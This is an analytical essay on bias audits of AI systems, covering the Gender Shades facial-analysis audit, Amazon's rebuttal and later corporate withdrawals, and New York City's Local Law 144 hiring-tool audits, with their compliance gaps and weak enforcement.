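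An audit can also make the next audit harder. By the time of *Saving Face*, IBM and Kairos had cut public access to their tools. Outsiders could find out that IBM's gap had halved by August 2018, but checking whether it shrank further became much harder.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, replied the day after the second study came out. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, AWS's general manager for artificial intelligence, Matt Wood, called the research misleading and made three main objections.

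He objected first that the researchers had tested the wrong thing. Labelling a face as male or female is facial analysis, which customers mostly use to search photo collections. Police use facial recognition, which compares one face with others to find a match, and in Rekognition the two rely on different technology and training data. ITIF, a Washington think tank, took the same view in its *Note to Press* (2019), complaining that nearly all the press coverage had confused the two.

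On this point Amazon was right about the press and partly right about the study. A 31% error rate at labelling gender does not mean that the police will arrest the wrong person 31% of the time, but it is still a serious fault in a product that Amazon was selling. Buolamwini told Congress that lawmakers should regulate facial analysis as well as facial recognition, because companies can use it to profile people without identifying them (*Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, 2019). She cited a report that IBM had used New York police footage to develop a tool that could search for people by skin tone. When NIST tested face matching, it found racial disparities there too.

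The second objection was that the researchers had tested an outdated version of Rekognition, since Amazon had improved it in November. The researchers tested all five products on the same day in August, when customers were still using the earlier version, so the later update does not make their result wrong.

Amazon's third objection concerned the confidence score that Rekognition attaches to each answer. The company advised police to rely only on matches scoring at least 99%, and Wood said he did not know what threshold the researchers had used. They had simply taken whichever label, male or female, the product rated more likely.

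Counting only high-confidence answers can make a product's error rate look much lower. In its own version of the test, IBM reported that its new model had an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with the researchers' 16.97%, but IBM counted only answers with a confidence above 99%. Suppose a product gets 17 of 100 women wrong. If a threshold removes 40 answers, including 15 of the wrong ones, the error rate falls to 2 in 60, or 3.3%, but the product gives no usable answer for 40 women. A company that reports accuracy above a threshold should therefore also report how many people in each group fell below it. Darker-skinned women are likely to be the most affected, because IBM's 2017 product gave its lowest confidence scores for them.

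Amazon also described two tests of its own. In the first, it had labelled the gender of 12,000 people, 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. In the second, it had compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces and found no false matches at the 99% threshold. The first sample was large enough to be informative, and the October 2019 result suggests that Rekognition's gender labels had improved. But Amazon published neither the error rates nor the photographs, and it sorted people by ethnicity, not skin type. The second test did not measure how many true matches the product missed, a number that tends to rise with the threshold. A 99% threshold also protects people only if the police use it. Amazon could recommend that threshold but gave no sign that its software enforced it.

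In April 2019, 26 researchers defended the audit, including Yoshua Bengio, a recent Turing Award winner, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*. They argued that Amazon had misrepresented the study's technical details. Their letter called Amazon's response "disappointing" and urged the company to examine whether the police should be using its products at all, Quartz reports in *AI experts are calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition*. Metz and Singer, in *AI experts question Amazon’s facial-recognition technology*, note that some of the signatories worked for Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Those affiliations gave the letter weight, although Amazon could have objected that Microsoft was a competitor.

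### From the audit to bans and withdrawals

People who wanted to restrict facial recognition soon cited the audit. Kamala Harris, then a senator, referred to it in letters to the EEOC, the FBI and the Federal Trade Commission. Amazon shareholders cited it when they asked the company to stop selling the technology to police, as did civil rights groups when they wrote to Axon, a supplier of police equipment. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, cited Buolamwini's research when he called for government regulation. These citations document the audit's influence, but they show only that the writers found it useful, and some of them would have written anyway.

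In May 2019, Buolamwini asked a House committee for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition. The *New York Times* had reported San Francisco's ban on the technology eight days earlier, on May 14, and Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, also acted. These local measures are less closely tied to the audit, because the American Civil Liberties Union had been campaigning for local control of police surveillance since before the second study, and it argued from privacy and police power as well as from errors. The audit probably helped such campaigns, but we cannot tell from the dates alone whether any city would have voted differently without it.

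The biggest change came in June 2020, during the protests against racism and police violence in the United States. IBM left the facial recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its product until there was a federal law. In press reports collected by MIT News, Quartz describes Gender Shades as the inspiration for IBM's decision, and NBC says Buolamwini's research helped persuade the companies to hold back.

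That plausibly explains why bias in facial recognition was already a familiar problem, but it does not explain the timing. Three competitors acted in the same month as the protests, more than two years after the first study and almost 17 months after the second. Amazon had spent part of those two years disputing the findings. The protests probably made the companies act, and the audit was probably one reason they chose to act on facial recognition rather than on something else.

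These commitments were voluntary, and their outcomes have differed. Amazon announced in May 2021 that its pause on police use would continue until further notice. It did not withdraw the product, and AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* still listed facial analysis, face comparison and face search in July 2026. In June 2022, four years after making its gender classifier much more accurate, Microsoft announced that it would retire the features of its Face service that inferred gender and age.

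### When accuracy is not the problem

Some critics think that an audit of error rates can do harm by getting the errors fixed. If people object to a technology because it fails on darker-skinned women, the vendor can fix those errors and may then sell a more effective surveillance tool with fewer people objecting. Raji and colleagues, who include both of the original auditors, make this argument about their own work in *Saving Face*. They warn that testing how well systems perform a task can make the task seem normal, even when nobody should be performing it.

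Every gender classification product in the audit sorted faces into two sexes, so the benchmark had to do the same. A product could therefore have earned a perfect score by matching the researchers' labels and still have treated transgender people badly. In her testimony, Buolamwini cited a report that Uber had deactivated the accounts of transgender drivers after its face check failed to recognise them.

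The repairs also created problems. IBM assembled a collection of a million faces to make its products work better for everyone. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) reports that IBM credited its "very fruitful relationship" with Buolamwini for informing the project. The photographs came from Flickr, where people had posted them under licences that allowed reuse but had never agreed to help train facial recognition. The pictures IBM now wanted most included those of the groups the audit was meant to protect.

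Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group, warned the House Oversight Committee in January 2020 that weak official standards could provide "checkbox certification" for a product without regard to how anyone would use it. The institute has since argued that audits in general risk entrenching the industry's power and distracting from structural remedies.

The criticism is right that an argument from error weakens as products improve. Someone who opposed police use only because of a 21% error rate lost most of their argument once Microsoft had reduced it to 1.5%. But that does not mean the auditors should have kept quiet about the errors. Buolamwini told Congress that people could abuse face-based tools "regardless of accuracy", and used the attention from the audit to ask for a moratorium. In this case, at least, better products did not prevent restrictions, as the companies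 improved their classifiers in 2018 and still withdrew from police work in 2020. An auditor can lower the risk by stating in the report which uses the test did not consider and that a small gap is not a reason to adopt the tool.

### Do other audits change what companies do?

Gender Shades became famous partly because it worked, so it is a poor guide to what usually happens. *AI auditing* (2024), a review of the field, treats it as an exception and reports that audit findings rarely come with demands for concrete systemic change, and that the effects of audits of data sets are often unclear. There have been other successes, though. The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection used to train image software, withdrew it after an audit, and Microsoft discontinued a collection of celebrity faces after the *Financial Times* investigated it.

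*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It reconstructs 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful. In 24, an organisation eventually abandoned the algorithm in at least one place. It calls large audits "highly effective" and points out that many organisations cited Gender Shades when they adopted moratoria on facial recognition.

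Publicity seems to have mattered in many of the other cases. Oregon's human services department had spent four years using a tool to predict child maltreatment. It decided to drop the tool two weeks after an Associated Press story, which had prompted questions from a US senator. Twitter promised to deal with bias in its image-cropping algorithm as soon as users began posting examples, and later stopped using the algorithm. Complaints that companies settled in private were less likely to lead to a fix. When an organisation refused to change, critics could go to court, but that took years. After an algorithm cut some people's home care in Idaho, their lawyers spent 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on experts, to obtain a settlement.

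The 24 out of 40 can't be treated as a success rate, because Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public documentation, and campaigns that fail quickly leave little. Their only evidence of the organisations' motives was public statements, and few organisations gave any. Many of their cases involved no audit, so the study cannot show how much an audit adds to a press campaign. Most of the auditors whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed had seen companies ignore their recommendations, though many of those audits were private and put no public pressure on the company.

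Facial analysis was also an unusually favourable target for an audit. Anyone could buy access to the products, errors were easy to recognise from the photographs, several large competitors sold nearly the same service, and the companies could fix much of the problem with more varied data. Few of these conditions hold for hiring tools, whose errors affect applicants rather than the employers who buy them. A hiring vendor might still lose business after a public audit if employers care about the result, but if they do not, someone else has to make the vendor respond.

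## Audits required by law: New York City's hiring rule

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 on July 5, 2023. The law bars employers in the city from using certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

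### Which tools and employers the law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, interpreted "substantially" narrowly in its 2023 rule. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The department's slides for auditors, *DCWP AEDT Educational Roundtable with Audit Industry*, give an example of the last case, in which recruiters pick ten applicants to interview and software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

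An employer can therefore take a tool outside the law's scope without changing the tool. Suppose a company ranks applicants by a software score worth 50%, an interview worth 30% and a written test worth 20%. The law applies because the score has the most weight. If the company makes the score and the interview worth 40% each, the law stops applying, although the software may still decide who gets the job. An applicant could therefore have the protection of an audit at one employer but not at another that uses the same software.

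The department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains the other limits. The law covers jobs done at least part of the time at an office in the city and remote jobs attached to one. It also covers employment agencies located in the city. It protects only people who have applied for a specific position or are up for promotion, so it does not cover software that searches a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply.

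The law holds the employer or employment agency responsible, not the vendor. A vendor may commission an audit for its customers, but the customers break the law if there is no valid audit. Wright and colleagues explain that a city can regulate the employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere.

### What the auditor calculates and the employer publishes

The rule defines an independent auditor as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment" who has had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The department keeps no list of approved auditors, and the employer or vendor can still choose the auditor and pay the fee.

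The department's first draft of the definition would have accepted auditors from within the same company if they had not worked on the tool. At a public hearing in January 2023, one speaker asked the department to restore that provision (*Hearing Transcript Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023), but the department refused.

The auditor has to calculate selection rates and impact ratios for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the 14 combinations of the two, for a total of 23 ratios. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The rule does not require ratios for age or disability. The employer must then post a summary on the jobs section of its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their rates and ratios, and the number of people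 whose group is unknown. It must also state when it began using the tool, and keep all this online until six months after it last uses the tool.

Some of these ratios will mean little because the groups are so small. In one of the rule's worked examples, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Two of the 14 combined groups contain only four people each, so a single person changes the group's rate by 25 percentage points. Ten of the 14 ratios are below 0.8, but with groups this small, a tool that treated everyone alike would almost certainly produce several such ratios too. In the other example, with 2,571 applicants, seven of 17 Native American women are selected, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90.

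Auditors may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and publish the group's size and rate. In the larger example, they could omit four groups, including the 17 Native American women. This avoids publishing unreliable ratios, but the same small groups go unexamined year after year. Wright and colleagues found that published audits left out about 20% of impact ratios under this rule, mostly those of Indigenous groups. Combining several years of records would have been better than omitting the ratios.

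An audit must use records of the tool's real decisions. If there are too few for a "statistically significant bias audit", the auditor may use test data instead. The department has not defined that phrase or set any requirements for test data. It forbids auditors from inferring an applicant's race or sex, so they can use only the race and sex that applicants have disclosed.

### No pass mark

The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 complies if it publishes the result, and can go on using the tool. Using a tool without ever commissioning an audit breaks the law, even if the tool treats every group alike. The department confirms in its answers that the law requires no particular action in response to a result, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

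At least ten business days before using such a tool, employers must also tell applicants who live in the city that they will use it and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses. The notice must explain how to request an alternative, but employers need not offer one unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it. An applicant who objects to the tool may therefore have to apply elsewhere. Wright and colleagues point out that even applicants offered a human reviewer cannot make an informed choice, because no law requires employers to publish the reviewer's impact ratio.

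The fine for a first violation is up to $500, and for each later one it is between $500 and $1,500. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation, and so is each failure to give notice. Wright and colleagues put the maximum for a year without an audit at $547,500, or $1,500 a day, though they note that the law does not say whether violations are also counted per tool, job or applicant. The law does not give applicants a new right to sue over a missing audit, but it preserves their right to sue under other laws.

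### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits. The employers were randomly sampled from a list of companies, most of which had hired recent Cornell graduates or were leading providers of internships. The students acted like diligent job seekers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and the researchers then checked the students' findings.

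| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents, but the researchers could not say how many of the others were breaking the law. Some might not use a hiring tool, might not have heard of the law, or might have decided that their tool was exempt. Others might still be looking for an auditor, or might have chosen not to publish an audit they had. Some might have emailed their notices or posted their documents where nobody could find them. The researchers call it "null compliance" when outsiders cannot tell a missing audit report from a lawful exemption.

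Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 employers were using covered tools, so the students' results can't show what share of employers using them complied. The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if 20 employers were using the tools, but only 9% if 200 were.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two supplied audits that the students had missed, and one said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Some of the 23 were no doubt right, but the researchers had no way to check their claims. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying the law did not cover its tool.

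The 18 published reports contained 13 different audits, since some employers had posted the same one, and only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Auditors gave a less favourable picture in a related set of interviews, saying that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market had an impact ratio below 0.8 for some group. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool.

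If employers publish mainly their good results, the public record makes hiring tools look fairer than they are. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers are doing this, but their evidence is what one would expect if they were. Their sample also overrepresents professional jobs for graduates, so employers of warehouse or shop workers may behave differently.

They recommend defining a covered tool by its purpose, so that any system that scores or ranks applicants would count, however much weight the employer gives it. They also want a public repository of audits, which would make audits easier to find but would not by itself end null compliance, because an employer missing from it could still be exempt. Every employer above a certain size would also have to declare whether it uses such a tool and explain any exemption it claims.

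### What 116 audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They searched for hundreds of hours and found 44 reports from 31 employers and vendors. The reports contained 116 audits, each of one tool for one type of position. Eleven auditors conducted them. The researchers, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, have published their data and code.

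Researchers found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although an industry survey found that over 98% of them use software to manage applications. This gap proves little about compliance, because much of that software does not score applicants.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. That figure is a share of audits, while the earlier finding that only nine of 386 ratios were that low is a share of ratios. If each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one. The later study also covered many more audits.

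All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, which tend to involve smaller groups than comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results that contained a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a white group. The rest showed no clear pattern, as one would expect if chance played a large part. The study did not test the ratios for statistical significance, so the 53% is not the share of tools that discriminate.

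An impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so it can never exceed 1, yet 54% of audits reported a ratio above 1. Most of these audits came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, whose method of combining data sometimes compared groups with one that was not the most selected.

### Pooled records and random numbers

Three-quarters of the reports used records of real decisions, 16% used test data, and 9% were unclear about which they used. Both kinds of data had serious problems.

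Auditors may pool the records of many employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the pooled result if it contributed some records or has never used the tool. The employers do not have to be hiring for similar jobs, and the rule sets no minimum contribution. A company that supplied 20 of 20,000 records could post the result as its own audit, even if its cut-off was much stricter than the other employers'. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's data was in the audit on its website. Pooling can also hide a disparity in a particular job, as it did with pymetrics.

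The same figures sometimes appeared in several employers' reports without explanation. For example, audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some results. The audits may have used pooled data, which may have been lawful, but a reader who found four reassuring audits could mistake the shared results for independent evidence.

Some of the test data had no connection with applicants. At least one auditor generated random scores with a standard Python function. In a large sample of random scores, about half of every group will be above the median, so all the impact ratios will be close to 1. A fair tool and one that rejected every woman would get the same result, because the test doesn't use the tool's decisions. Other test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. The department had left test data unregulated so that good practice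 could develop, but it could also have developed under a requirement to run the actual tool on realistic applications.

The yearly requirement did not always produce new evidence either. The researchers found follow-up reports for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some follow-ups appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier report, so they could not have shown any change in the tool or its applicants. Employers and auditors also tended to post a new audit at the same web address as the previous one, which erased it. Employers must state when they began using a tool, but 86% of the audits lacked this date.

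### Applicants whose group is unknown

The most common problem was missing information about race or sex. In 83% of audits, some applicants had not given it, and in several they outnumbered those who had. The rule requires auditors to report the number of these applicants but lets them leave those applicants out when calculating the ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference the missing people could make. Suppose that *s* of a group's *n* known applicants were selected and that *x* applicants are of unknown group. If all *x* belonged to the group, its true selection rate would lie between

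*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

The tool rejected all the unknown applicants in the first case and selected all of them in the second. Dividing each figure by the highest group selection rate gives the limits of the impact ratio.

For example, suppose that a tool selected 45 of a group's 100 known applicants, that the best group's rate is 50%, and that another 50 applicants are of unknown group. The published ratio would be 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9, well above four-fifths. But if all 50 belonged to the first group, its rate would be 45 ÷ 150 = 30% if none of them were selected, a ratio of 0.6, and 95 ÷ 150 = 63% if all of them were, a ratio of 1.27. The group could therefore be at a serious disadvantage or a clear advantage. At the higher rate, it would be the most selected group, and the group that had seemed to do best would have a ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.63 = 0.79, just below four-fifths.

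The limits are wide because they assume the most extreme case. The researchers also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants are divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. An auditor could also narrow the range by checking how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, which its records should show. The table applies each approach to the example, keeping the best group's rate at 50%.

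| What the auditor assumes or knows | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 may belong to the group | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Half belong to it, as among known applicants | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Any number may belong to it, but the tool selected 24 of the 50 | 0.71 | 1.11 |

Under the extreme assumption, 70% of the published impact ratios could be below 0.8. Under the milder one, 28% could. Neither figure estimates how many actually are, because even the milder assumption allows for the tool having rejected every unknown member of a group. Gerchick and colleagues doubt that the milder assumption holds, because people who decline to state their race may differ from those who answer. The extreme assumption, that everyone who declined belongs to the same group, is even less likely to hold.

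The city's own example has the same weakness. It reports a ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants and adds that the tool also assessed 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black, the true ratio could be anywhere between 0.51 and 1.27.

Some companies nevertheless described their results with great confidence. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. BABL AI, which has ties to Lam and colleagues, gave tools a "pass" in audits that lacked demographic data for most applicants. The researchers found no published BABL AI audit that a tool had failed. Lam and colleagues are right that a clear verdict helps readers, but the auditor also needs a published standard for when missing data make a verdict impossible. Gerchick and colleagues recommend such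 guidelines and want auditors to publish the limits that missing data place on each ratio.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the rule from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

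The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. Applicants who wanted to complain had trouble doing so. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The department had also checked 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies, they found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. One company may account for several of these. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

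The choice of companies may matter more than the number of violations. All 32 came from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the department was checking employers that had at least tried to comply and not those that had published nothing. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to look for violations proactively. The Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it. The department could use it to find out which employers without an audit are exempt, which outside researchers cannot do.

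The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak because the department rarely looked for violations and so was unlikely to find them. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, review audits more thoroughly and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account agrees with theirs on the main findings.

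WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since expanded the department's budget and staff, and that it has a new research and analytics division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The law firm advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools before the department contacts them. The city has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under *Local Law 25 of 2026*. More staff could help the department find missing audits, but under Local Law 144 it still could not penalise an employer for a low ratio.

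### Cost, scope and legal risk

Employers and auditors have reasonable complaints about the law, including its cost. Each employer needs an audit every year, though the vendor usually built the tool and holds most of the data. Pooling employers' data lets a vendor commission one audit for many customers. It also helps employers with too few applicants to produce a meaningful result alone. A better rule would keep the shared audit but require separate figures for each employer that has enough applicants.

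Auditors have trouble getting the data they need, according to interviews that Gerchick and colleagues cite, and some worry that the vague rules let less careful competitors choose whichever data look best. The definition of a covered tool also causes honest confusion, because an employer may not know whether its recruiters give a score more weight than an interview, especially if no one wrote the weights down.

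The most serious complaint is that complying can be riskier than not complying. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 gives any rejected applicant evidence for a discrimination claim, while one that publishes nothing risks a fine that the city has seldom imposed. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore advise clients to keep an unfavourable audit private. They argue that a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's penalties. However, the case they cite, over software that rejected older applicants, settled for $365,000, which is less than the city could in theory fine an employer for a year of violations. The likelihood of each outcome probably matters more than its maximum cost.

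DLA Piper advises employers to consider having outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which generally keeps such advice confidential. This can help a company find and fix a fault early, but the public may see only the version of the audit that follows the fix.

One solution would be a safe harbour, which would give legal protection to employers that publish their audit results. If it prevented applicants from suing over a disparity, it would reward disclosure by taking a remedy away from the people the law is meant to protect. A narrower version could reduce penalties for employers that publish promptly and fix the problem within a set time, while leaving applicants free to claim compensation. Higher and more certain fines for missing audits would also give employers less reason to hide a bad result.

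### What a low ratio means in law

Because Local Law 144 has no pass mark, a low ratio has legal consequences only under other laws. It now matters less at the federal level, where an April 2025 executive order told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The Justice Department's opinion against the EEOC's guidelines followed more than a year later. Applicants can still sue under Title VII, and New York City's Human Rights Law, which a separate city commission enforces, also covers practices with a disparate impact.

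One lawsuit may extend liability to vendors. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job seeker Derek Mobley argues that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using its software. In May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 and over seek to join a nationwide claim about age. Neither decision settled whether the software discriminates. In October 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the case as a test of whether vendors can face discrimination claims. A New York audit would be of little use in the age claim because it does not have to cover age.

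Some states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has treated the use of AI in employment decisions as a civil rights violation if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Employers there may not use zip codes as a proxy for such groups, and must tell employees when they use AI for these decisions. Illinois does not require an audit, but a claim of discriminatory effect would need evidence such as a low impact ratio. The state has postponed its detailed rules on notices.

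California's employment regulations have explicitly covered automated decision systems since October 2025. Under these regulations, evidence of anti-bias testing is relevant to a claim or a defence, as are the testing's quality, how recent it is, and what the employer did about the results. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes the requirements on employers there as increasingly complex. Connecticut's new law, whose rules for hiring tools take effect on October 1, 2027, requires notices rather than audits but also allows courts to consider anti-bias testing. Under such laws, a careful audit can help an employer defend itself if the employer acts on the findings. An employer in New York has less reason to look for problems, because Local Law 144 gives it no credit for fixing them.

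The EU's AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk and requires providers to check their data for bias, keep records and arrange for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest. The act sets no minimum impact ratio and lets providers of hiring systems assess their own compliance without an outside auditor.
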